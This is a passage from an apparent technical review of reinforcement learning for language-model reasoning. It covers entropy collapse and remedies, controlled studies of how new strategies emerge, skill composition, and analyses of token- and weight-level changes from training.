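| RLOO | 53 ± 5% | 77 ± 2% | 53 ± 1% |

ADAPO beat GRPO on AppWorld by 7 and 11 points, well beyond the variation between runs. REPO-R's lead over the ordinary adaptive bonus is too small to distinguish from chance. On AIME with the 32B model, GRPO beat DAPO, ADAPO and REPO-R. DAPO did worst there, and its entropy rose to about six times its starting level.

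Petrenko and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's developers had already optimised it heavily for problems like those in AIME, whereas AppWorld required it to discover new behaviour. The AIME results come from whichever checkpoint did best on the test itself, which inflates every method's score.

RLOO had the highest or nearly the highest score in every column, without any method for preserving entropy. Jin and colleagues likewise found that making one update per batch left more entropy than making four. Using each batch only once may therefore limit the narrowing by itself, though it slows training because sampling and updating have to alternate.

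The ranking also changed with the starting model. On AppWorld with the older Qwen2.5-32B, LOOP, a close relative of GRPO, avoided rapid entropy collapse, while RLOO did not. But LOOP, RLOO, DAPO and ADAPO all finished between 72% and 75% on the same test. The older model succeeded on nearly 40% of these tasks before training, compared with less than 10% for Qwen3, so exploration may have mattered less.

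The strongest reason to preserve entropy may be its benefit to later training rather than to immediate accuracy. Petrenko and colleagues took 8B models trained on AIME and continued training them on AppWorld, then repeated the experiment in the opposite order. Models trained first with GRPO learned the second task poorly. Those trained first with DAPO or REPO-R started the second stage with more entropy and learned more, on average over three runs.

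### Rounding errors

The same researchers traced some entropy loss to rounding. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format, before calculating the ratio used for clipping. A token with probability 0.01 has a log-probability of about −4.61, and near that value bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/32. The calculated ratio therefore changes in steps of about 3%, so some tokens reach a clipping limit too early or too late.

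In a DAPO run, rounding made tokens reach the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often, the opposite of what Clip-Higher is meant to do. Rounding changed the clipping of fewer than one token in a thousand. Petrenko and colleagues also prove that rounding raises the ratio on average. This bias is less than 0.01% for a token with a probability near 0.01, so the measured shift in clipping is better evidence than the theorem.

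When they removed this rounding and switched training to float16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose rapidly instead of collapsing. They conclude that some of the entropy collapse in earlier studies may have come from numerical errors rather than from the algorithms. When remedies are tested on different software, differences in their results could therefore be partly due to rounding.

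### Entropy bonuses and incoherent text

The most direct remedy is to add a bonus of β times the token entropy to the objective, but β is hard to set. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with β = 0.001, entropy stayed under control. With β = 0.005, it exploded by step 40, and the model wrote mostly meaningless strings of tokens.

The size of the vocabulary explains much of this. Suppose three sensible tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an entropy of 1.03 nats. Making them equally likely adds only 0.07 nats. Spreading a tenth of the probability evenly over 150,000 other tokens adds 1.41 nats, about 20 times as much. The bonus therefore rewards nonsense more than a better balance among sensible options. If this happened at every position, about 88% of 20-token passages would contain at least one stray token. Each stray token also makes the token after it harder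 to predict, so entropy spreads along the response.

Jiang and colleagues designed SIREN to avoid this. It calculates entropy only over the most likely tokens at each position, and only at the positions with the highest entropy, where the reasoning is more likely to branch. It penalises the squared distance of this entropy from its starting level, rather than rewarding ever more entropy.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SIREN averaged 46.1% accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.2% for Dr. GRPO and 44.5% for an ordinary fixed bonus. The gain over Dr. GRPO was larger with majority voting (54.6% against 48.7%), but seven extra AIME problems account for 4.7 of the 5.9 points. SIREN also did better on a smaller Qwen model and on Llama-3.1-8B, so its advantage isn't limited to one starting model.

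An adaptive bonus, like the one Jin and colleagues used, avoids having to choose a single β. Theirs barely changed accuracy in mathematics, but an adaptive bonus raised GRPO's success rate on AppWorld by 2 to 4 points.

### Penalties for forgetting

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replace the usual KL penalty with penalties based on the forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that averages the two policies' KL divergences from their midpoint. They sample responses from the initial policy and penalise the trained policy for making them unlikely. They report higher pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries, and less forgetting on other tasks.

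The running example shows why the direction of the KL penalty matters. In the unpenalised run, method B's probability falls from 5% to 0.1% by the time the success rate reaches 99%. This drop contributes 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.001) = 0.20 nats to the forward KL but 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.05) = −0.004 nats to the usual reverse KL, so the drop barely changes the usual penalty.

But the forward KL also penalises the policy for making wrong answers less likely. The total probability of the sixteen wrong answers falls from 64% to 1%, which adds 2.7 nats to the penalty, far more than the loss of B adds. The penalty is therefore most useful on prompts the initial policy already answers well, or with a reference that leaves out wrong answers, such as the filtered model that Kruszewski and colleagues use.

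### Rewards for rare answers and distinct roles

GX-Chen and colleagues' reward bonus and inverse probability scaling both favour unlikely responses. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar idea to final answers, which are much easier to count than solution methods. One version adds a bonus for answers that have rarely appeared earlier in training, and the other penalises answers that repeat within a batch. The paper reports that both versions improved accuracy and reduced the loss of diversity across several models and datasets.

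Its main finding about narrowing is that as the policy concentrates on one answer to each solved problem, its attempts at unsolved problems also become more alike. This is a problem because unsolved problems still need varied attempts. The finding fits Zhou's account, in which updates from easy problems make rare solutions to hard problems less likely. A bonus for rare answers counteracts the effect by steering the policy away from a wrong answer that it keeps repeating. Like inverse probability scaling applied to final answers, the bonus can't protect alternative methods that lead to the same answer.

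For open-ended requests, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to answer in several roles. The system prompt identifies each role only by number, as in "You are role 3", and the model has to learn what distinguishes the roles. In each training group, six roles respond to the same request. Each response receives a diversity reward based on its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five, so one outlier can't earn the reward for the whole group.

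MoDA gives its diversity reward only to responses above a quality threshold. It sets the threshold separately for each request by using a reward model to score five responses from the initial policy. It also penalises excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting, which would otherwise be easy ways to make responses differ.

After this training, 100 responses from Qwen3-8B to "Name a shade of blue" included 40 distinct shades, compared with 18 before. On a set of ideation and creative-writing tasks, embedding-based diversity rose by 156%, and average pass@1 on seven general benchmarks rose by 10 percentage points. The training reward was also an embedding distance, so the count of shades is more independent evidence than the diversity score. Leaving out the role number returns the model to its standard mode, so a user can choose between one answer and a varied set. These results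 concern open-ended writing and don't show whether roles would preserve different methods for solving a math problem.

### Accuracy, coverage and repeated runs

These trials rarely showed wider coverage along with better accuracy. In the 7B runs by Yu and colleagues, EP-GRPO preserved the coverage that ordinary GRPO lost, but no objective raised pass@64 on MATH500 above its starting level. In the trial by Cai and colleagues, the curriculum that raised coverage substantially also used solutions from a teacher model.

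The smaller differences are weak evidence because runs were not repeated. On AppWorld, the standard deviation between runs of one method was often about 3 percentage points. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 4.2 points, which falls to 2.4 with three runs of each method. By that standard, few of the differences between the single runs by Yu and colleagues are reliable. Most of these trials also used Qwen models, and Petrenko and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 show that the ranking of methods can change even within one model family.

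### Case reports from agents

Agents are expensive to train, so reports often describe only one run of each version. Verma trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The first version had no entropy control, and its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats in 250 steps while learning stalled. A large entropy bonus in the second version made the output incoherent, and training was still unstable with a smaller bonus in the third. The fourth version used only Clip-Higher, which delayed the entropy collapse but didn't prevent it.

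The fifth version combined Clip-Cov with Clip-Higher and a reward that credited good search behaviour only when the answer was correct. Entropy overshot and then settled. Verma first described it as stable at 0.73 nats, then corrected this to a slow decline towards 0.64. Both values are well over three times the first version's starting level, so this run raised entropy rather than preserving it. Verma recorded only a few entropy values per run and interpolated between them, so the published curve is weak evidence that the swings shrank steadily.

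The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. The fifth version scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but that test used only about 36 questions. Two later 500-question tests gave 55.6% and 44.0%, a gap that is probably too large to be sampling error. Verma considers the fifth version the best of the family but leaves its absolute score unresolved. Because the reward changed as well, it's unclear from this run how much Clip-Cov contributed.

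Training can be stable without improving the model, as Verma found when training a coding agent from Qwen3-14B. Without entropy control, the agent's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 nats in about 30 steps, and its responses shrank to about four tokens. Clip-Cov and a KL penalty kept the next version running. After several more changes, the sixth version remained stable for 146 steps but didn't learn to solve more tasks. Verma attributes this lack of improvement to tasks that were too hard for the model.

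In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervene only after training shows signs of trouble. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to research questions on the web using text and images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. Their rule compares recent averages of token entropy and answer scores with those from an earlier window. It intervenes when several checks in a row find that entropy has fallen sharply while scores have barely changed. If scores rise as entropy falls, the policy may only be making fewer mistakes, so the rule does not intervene.

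When the rule triggers, the program restores the policy and the optimiser from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. It then restarts training with an entropy bonus of 0.005 and lowers the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. In the reported run, training went back to step 20 and continued to step 25. Entropy eventually recovered, and the restarted run scored higher in validation than the original continuation. A bonus of the same nominal strength made Qwen2.5-Math-7B incoherent by step 40, so it may have mattered that this run used it only briefly.

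Tai and colleagues report one rescue, in which they changed both the bonus and the learning rate. Restarting from step 20 with the original settings would show whether new random samples alone could have produced the recovery. The model scored 42.3% on validation at step 25 with a limit of 75 rounds of tool use, and 35.7% in the main benchmark comparison with a limit of 50. Comparing the step 25 score with that of a checkpoint tested under a lower limit would make the rescue look more effective than it was.

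## Synthetic worlds where the pretraining is known

On one question in the study by Cheng and colleagues, the trained model used binary search, which the base model had not used in any of its 16 responses. With an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether such a method was absent before reinforcement learning, rare, or copied from one of the many programs in the pretraining text. Some researchers therefore write the pretraining data themselves, usually for a small model and an artificial task, so they know what the model learned from.

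### A grammar with a length limit

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses a world built from 20 letters and a set of rewriting rules. Each letter can expand into one to three different strings of two to six letters. No two rules produce the same string, so each of these strings can contract back to only one letter.

Suppose that a can expand to bc, and c can expand to ae. Starting from a, someone could write bc, then bae, then bbce, expanding one letter each time. Contracting retraces the path:

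bbce → bae → bc → a

The pretraining data consisted of random chains of 5 to 50 rewrites, with exactly one rule applied per line. The chains mixed expansions with contractions and had no target result. A 12-layer Transformer learned to continue them.

In the reinforcement learning stage, each prompt gave the model a long string and the single letter from which the researchers had generated it. The model had to write a chain leading back to that letter. The reward was 1 if the chain was in the right format, each line began with the string that ended the previous one, and the last string was the target letter, and 0 otherwise. The checker did not test whether each rewrite obeyed the rules.

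A limit of 256 tokens made most of the problems hard. At the easiest of the five levels, a solution with one rule per line fits within the limit. At the higher levels it doesn't, so the model has to find a shorter one. If there were room for only two lines in the example, this would fit:

bbce → bae → a

The last line goes straight from bae to a, which validly compresses two contractions, ae to c and then bc to a.

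Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of the held-out problems and none at the two hardest levels. Its chance of solving a typical hard problem was therefore very small, though not necessarily zero. After training with GRPO, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. The length limit is part of the reason for the base model's failures. With a higher limit, a chain of single contractions would also solve these problems, so the model learned a shorter procedure for a task whose basic steps it could already perform.

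### From single steps to chunks

Because the rules are known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every rewrite the model produced during training. Single contractions strengthened first, then two kinds of compressed step appeared and overtook them. Some merged successive contractions, as in bae → a, and others carried out independent contractions together, as in bcae → ac. Finally, the model settled on a stable set of compressed steps and reused them across problems. The transitions between these phases came at roughly 5,000 and 12,500 training iterations.

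The researchers call this procedural chunking, by analogy with human skill. Chess experts see familiar groups of pieces as units, and mathematicians turn a long derivation into a lemma they can cite in one line.

The intermediate levels probably helped. A problem slightly over the limit needs only one compressed step, so one lucky attempt can earn the reward, while the hardest problems need several in the same response. The star-shaped network puzzle in Prakash and Buvanesh's study showed the same dependence on easier problems.

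### Learning from failed rollouts

To find out what reinforcement learning added, the researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples rollouts from the policy, discards the failures and trains on the successes by ordinary next-token prediction. Both methods used the same prompts, groups of four rollouts and the same KL penalty. Rejection fine-tuning improved quickly at first and then stalled. It produced many invalid rewrites that looked like shortcuts, while GRPO concentrated its attempts on valid compressed steps. Narrowing therefore helped here, because GRPO did better by trying fewer kinds of rewrite.

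Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference through the advantages. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group succeed, and some feature, such as a particular shortcut, appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Each success has an advantage of √((G − n)/n), and each failure has −√(n/(G − n)). Adding the advantages of all rollouts that contain the feature gives

√(n(G − n)) × [k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)]

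The square root is positive in any mixed group, so the bracket determines the sign. For a given prompt, GRPO promotes features that are more common among successes than among failures, and suppresses features that are more common among failures.

For example, suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. An invalid shortcut appears in one success and five failures, so its total is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2. A valid compressed step appears in the other success and in no failures, so its total is +1.73. Rejection fine-tuning trains on only the two successes, but on all of their steps, including the shortcut.

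This explanation is limited, because the same paper proves that the two methods push the policy in the same direction when samples are unlimited and updates are very small, since making successes more likely takes probability away from everything else. The difference must therefore come from small samples, where training copies accidental features of a few successes, which then reappear in the next round of rollouts.

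The formula also does nothing to discourage an invalid step that reliably earns the reward. Under the stated rule, the checker would have accepted a single line that jumped from the prompt to the target letter, even if the grammar didn't allow the jump. Contrast within a group can explain why GRPO dropped invalid steps that often led to failure, but not why the policy didn't learn to jump every time. Perhaps the pretrained model almost never proposed such a jump.

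### The ingredients in pretraining

The researchers also varied the pretraining data by changing how much weight the generator gave to contractions. If a string allowed three expansions and one contraction, all equally weighted, the next line would be a contraction 25% of the time. Multiplying the contraction's weight by four raises this to 57%. A higher weight produces data with more contractions and more runs of several contractions in a row.

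Reinforcement learning never reliably produced compressed steps at a low weight, but at higher weights they appeared earlier and more often. To separate the effect of the share of contractions from that of run length, the researchers made another dataset with about the same share as a weight of two produces, but with shorter runs. The model trained on it behaved much like one trained with a weight of one. The number of contractions in pretraining therefore mattered less than whether they came in sequences, which compressed steps are built from.

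### Boolean circuits in a pretrained model

Each letter in the grammar is a fixed symbol, so the small model might have memorised bae → a as a string without learning a general operation. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on circuits of logical operations. They replaced the names of the operations with arbitrary tokens and fine-tuned the model on what each token did and how to eliminate one operation per line. They then used GRPO to reward correct final answers, with a limit of 128 tokens.

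The fine-tuned model solved 39 of the 40 problems that fitted within the limit, but rarely solved the longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, at the four harder levels, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used at least one valid compressed step, and none contained an invalid step.

The table shows how well the model applied four compressed simplifications to new circuits. Fine-tuning had included no examples of these simplifications. X and Y can stand for any expression. XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so Y XOR Y is always false.

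| Simplification to X | Required during GRPO | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model had learned operations rather than fixed strings. It also extended them to the third simplification, where, as in the first two, part of the expression always has the same value. The fourth works differently, and the model never used it.

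Qwen3-4B's pretraining data surely included Boolean algebra, and the model might have recognised the disguised operations. But it never used the fourth simplification, a standard textbook identity that it probably would have used at least once if it were simply recalling the subject. This is fairly good evidence that the model built a new procedure, though it comes from a few dozen circuits.

### Amplifying one format from a known mixture

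Other controlled work found mostly amplification. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and up to three collections of solved problems. Two of the collections, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, contain solutions written as code, each in its own recognisable style. The third, OpenMathInstruct2, contains solutions in ordinary prose. The researchers could therefore tell from a response's format which collection it imitated.

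The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K, mainly with PPO. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format during the first pass through the problems, when its accuracy also rose most. Pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end. Raising the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some prose solutions, kept pass@64 steady and left single-attempt accuracy about the same.

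The winning format was not always the most common or the most accurate one:

- One small model began with 62% of its responses in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but converged on TinyGSM.
- When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares were similar but OpenMathInstruct1 won. TinyGSM responses had been more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell.
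- The 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three collections converged on prose, its rarest format at the start, although its TinyGSM responses were more accurate.

Plain gradient ascent explains the first case. Its updates depend on a format's advantage as well as its share, so a more accurate minority format can overtake a common one. The other two cases need a further cause. Accuracy within the winning format may have improved faster during training, which would eventually reverse the starting order.

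Reinforcement learning also did more than amplify a format. Training on GSM8K raised one larger model's accuracy from 33.4% to 43.6% on the harder MATH500 problems, which weren't part of its reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues found gains on MATH500 of 4.0 to 10.4 percentage points across all five mixtures they compared.

Reinforcement learning can make a model succeed at a task it was failing just by amplifying a method it rarely uses. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The pretraining data mixed short solutions with a few long, step-by-step ones. Next-token prediction alone needed extreme amounts of data or computation to learn the task, but adding reinforcement learning made it learnable. The paper proves this for a simplified linear model,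 as long as the share of long solutions isn't exponentially small in the number of bits.

### Choosing a method for each problem

The problems in GSM8K are similar enough that one format can serve for all of them. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used two kinds of problem that favour different methods. Qwen2.5-1.5B did arithmetic in a system of 11 numbers written as arbitrary symbols. It had either to apply a list of operations to a known number, which suits working forward through the list, or to recover an unknown starting number from the result, which suits undoing the operations in reverse order.

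Fine-tuning taught the model one or both methods on problems with 2 to 5 operations. The table gives accuracy on problems with 6 to 9 operations:

| Methods taught | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 operations | After training on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

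The model that knew both methods learned within about 40 steps to choose the one that suited each problem. Its choices became more predictable for any one problem, but it kept both methods. When 90% of the training problems favoured working forward, the share of forward solutions rose to match. The model had only learned when to use each method, but counting methods across all responses would have made this look like the amplification seen in *Echo Chamber*.

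Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge in any of their runs, so the models that started with one method never learned the other. Training on harder problems made an existing method more reliable, most clearly for backward reasoning, whereas training on easy problems made the single-method models slightly worse on the harder ones.

### Composing known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They taught 25 string functions, each with a meaningless name, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so it turns "hello" into "helo". Another reverses a string, so applying it next gives "oleh". They had the model generate solutions with the definitions provided, then trained it on those solutions with the definitions removed.

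The next stage trained the model on single functions or on pairs. The tests combined functions that it had not practised in that stage:

| Next stage of training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% | About 15% |

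On problems with three functions, more than half of the starting model's responses ignored the composition entirely. This error disappeared after reinforcement learning on pairs, and most remaining failures came from misapplying a single function. On problems with five functions, a model trained on single functions and pairs led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. This widening lead is the reverse of the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found.

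The skill also carried over to Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With three numbers, accuracy rose from about 17% to 35%, although the reinforcement learning had used only strings. A model that hadn't first learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

These results show that the training made composition far more reliable, but not where the ability came from. Llama's pretraining data is not public and must have included many nested functions, so, as Abdulsalam and colleagues point out, the training may have amplified a pattern that was already there. The first stage, fine-tuning on about 116,000 examples with one function each, may even have hidden that pattern by teaching the model to stop after one function. Training on pairs would then have undone this habit.

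### Why the composition results differ

Training a model on separate skills often doesn't teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on isolated mathematical skills and found that success on each rarely carried over to problems that needed them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on composed tasks, because this also improves the individual skills. Both results agree with the first row of the table above.

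Two other studies conflict with Yuan and colleagues more directly. In another experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts gave no improvement unless fine-tuning had included some two-part problems. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) trained models to write small programs that transform grids. After fine-tuning on one-step programs alone, GRPO produced no successful two-step programs. When fine-tuning included two-step examples, GRPO raised pass@64 by 2.1 percentage points, but the gain disappeared at 256 attempts or more.

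Much of the disagreement may come from how often the model succeeded at the start of training. Yuan and colleagues' starting model could solve many of the pairs given enough attempts, so GRPO-style training had successes to reinforce. The grid models had no such successes, and problems with three to five parts are harder to start with than pairs.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied the difficulty of the RL training problems. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on word problems needing 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and counted a response as correct only if its reasoning was correct too. No choice of RL training problems raised pass@128 within the pretraining range, where it was already near its maximum. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally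 solve, raised pass@128 at that difficulty and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gains vanished when the training problems were too far beyond the pretraining range.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much pretraining data from a new setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can extend its reasoning there. They changed the setting of the word problems, for instance from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, and included only the simplest problems from the new setting in the pretraining data. When these made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

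Composition can also be partial. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown reused smaller calculations in expressions of unfamiliar shapes. The models learned shallow, balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

### From small worlds to large models

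The grammar study disproves the general claim that reinforcement learning can only make complete solutions from pretraining more likely, but it doesn't show how often a large model builds new procedures. The study's length limit made compression the only honest way to solve most of the problems. An ordinary reasoning model may have thousands of tokens to spare, so it can get the same reward with a long, plain solution. The small model's pretraining data also contained no compressed steps, whereas data drawn from much of the web includes many lemmas, shortcuts and nested programs. Reinforcement learning therefore has more complete methods to amplify in a large model and less need to assemble new ones.

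The dependence on occasional success should carry over better, because it follows from the update rule, not the model's size. The winning method is harder to predict. In *Echo Chamber*, models of two sizes converged on different formats after the same pretraining, so testing only the smaller model would have led to the wrong prediction for the larger one. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and found that the mix of pretraining data mattered more than size for whether early reinforcement learning worked. Its data contained more mathematics than typical web text, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds for the largest models.

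## Inspection of tokens, weights and activations

Researchers rarely know everything that went into a large model's pretraining, but they can compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. They can see which token probabilities changed, and how the weights (the model's parameters) and activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes) changed. The change looks small at each level, and some researchers infer from this that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the model already had.

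### Forking tokens

Most tokens in a chain of thought are almost certain before the model draws them. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672 nats. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" had the highest average entropy, while word endings and pieces of formulas had the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because the reasoning often branches there.

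To test this idea, they changed the sampling temperature separately at the forks and elsewhere. Lowering it hurt accuracy much more at the forks than elsewhere. Raising it worked much better at the forks than elsewhere, where it could turn the output into nonsense.

They then trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, once on all tokens and once on only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks:

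| Model | Average, all tokens | Average, forks only | Change on AIME 2024 | Change on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| 14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | +5.2 | +4.8 |
| 32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | +7.7 | +11.0 |

Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens made it much less accurate. These experiments show that updates at high-entropy positions are enough to produce the gains. The size of the advantage over ordinary training is less certain. The largest difference, 11 points on AIME 2025, is about three problems out of 30. The models trained only on high-entropy tokens also wrote responses 24–61% longer, so extra reasoning may explain part of the advantage. Llama-3.1-8B could barely learn from the training problems until the researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 solutions from a Qwen model. They consider their Llama result less convincing.

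Leaving out 80% of the tokens also removes less than 80% of the update. When the policy samples a token with probability p, the update pushes that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.5 for a token at 50% and 0.001 for one at 99.9%. Nearly certain tokens therefore contribute little to the update even when it includes them.

Similar arithmetic affects a correlation reported in *What Broke & Why*. Verma compared 2,048 token positions in mathematics responses before and after 200 steps of training. The rank correlation between a position's entropy and how much training changed it was 0.95, and the top 10% of positions by entropy accounted for 70% of the total change. But the same change to a logit has a larger effect on probabilities where the model is undecided. Raising a logit by 1 increases a token's probability from 50% to 73%, or from 0.1% to 0.27%, and the first increase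 is about 135 times as large. Even if training changed logits equally at every position, its effect would look concentrated at the high-entropy ones.

Training mostly preserved the positions where the model was most uncertain about the next token. After 1,360 steps, the 14B model shared 87% of its highest-entropy positions with its base model, compared with 20% expected by chance.

Later studies question whether high entropy identifies real choices. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that high entropy also flags choices between near-synonyms, such as "company" and "company's". Its own test substitutes a different token and samples several continuations to see whether the change matters. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. In *Low-probability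 Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the highest-entropy tokens were mostly ordinary terms like "sqrt" and line breaks, while "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" appeared among the least probable tokens. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) treats entropy and low probability as complementary signals, since the two often occur together.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) sorted tokens by how widely the model spread its attention over earlier text, which is a different measure from next-token entropy. Training on only the tokens with the widest attention was prone to collapse, whereas training on random 20% subsets stably approximated the full update. A small share of tokens can therefore be enough even if they aren't selected for high entropy. Training on only the low-entropy 80% fails, which is better evidence that high-entropy positions matter, though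 it doesn't show that the model chooses between strategies there.

### The leading direction of the weight change

A weight matrix is a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers, a vector, into another. Subtracting the original matrix from the trained one gives the change, ΔW. Singular value decomposition breaks that change into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input points along one direction, v, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, u, to the output. The singular value σ gives the part's strength, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. Each part has rank 1, meaning all its outputs lie along a single line. The overall size of ΔW is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

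Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the first part of the change to each matrix, scaled it to the size of the full change, and added it to the base model. They report that this recovered over 99% of the performance gains from reinforcement learning across 13 models and 10 training algorithms.

This figure appears to be relative accuracy, which is the reconstructed model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's, rather than the share of the gain recovered. If the base model scored 60% and the trained model 80%, a reconstruction that scored 79.2% would have a relative accuracy of 99% but would recover only 96% of the gain. The unchanged base model would already have a relative accuracy of 75%.

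Adding the part to a base model is an intervention, so the result shows that one direction per matrix can be enough, though the rest of the change may not be negligible. In a DAPO run, the first part had 19.3% of the full change's size, so the researchers had to make it about five times as strong. Several other strong parts also produced substantial gains when tested alone, which suggests that the useful change is spread redundantly over several directions.

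The model trained with supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, depended on many directions. Keeping only the first part of its change gave a relative accuracy of 2.5% on MATH500. Stretching may have caused some of that loss, because the part had to grow about thirteenfold and the original change was already far larger than in reinforcement learning. But keeping 90% of the directions, which should need almost no stretching, still gave only 47%.

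### Predicting later checkpoints

Cai and colleagues also found that the leading output direction, u₁, changed almost linearly with accuracy as training progressed. The average R² was 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit. Their method AlphaRL fits this relationship to early checkpoints and calculates the update that should give full accuracy. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks for Qwen3-8B:

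| Algorithm | After 40% of training | 40% plus AlphaRL | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| GRPO | 45.3% | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| RLOO | 46.4% | 48.5% | 50.8% |

AlphaRL closed 99% of the remaining gap for DAPO, 66% for GRPO and 47% for RLOO. Its target is a relative accuracy of 1 on MATH500. If that again means accuracy relative to the fully trained model, the forecast uses a score that someone who stopped training early wouldn't have.

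Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, tested a different kind of rank-1 structure. They wrote the changes to a matrix at each checkpoint as one row, stacked the rows and decomposed the stack. Rank 1 here means the matrix moves along one line during training, although the pattern of changes along that line can have any rank. Their method, RELEX, extends the line from the first 15–20% of training. On the MATH benchmark, its forecasts for three models scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4%, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% after full training. AlphaRL scored 67.3%, 80.7% and 85.0% with the same amount of training as RELEX.

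Other results on linearity conflict, although a line can fit a finished run well and still forecast poorly. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports linear fits with an R² above 0.7 for most weights and token log-probabilities. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that lines fitted to the first ten checkpoints failed to predict more than half of the parameter updates over the next five.

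A forecast can also predict accuracy well without predicting every weight well, because most of the rise in accuracy comes at the start of training. For the smallest model that Wei and colleagues tested, the forecast for step 100 gave 84% of the accuracy gain that full training reached at step 500.

### What the other directions do

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, tested whether the remaining directions are noise. Every 10 steps of GRPO, they kept only the first part of the accumulated change. Training rewards ended much lower than in ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was only slightly lower. They conclude that the other directions mainly help the model fit its training problems.

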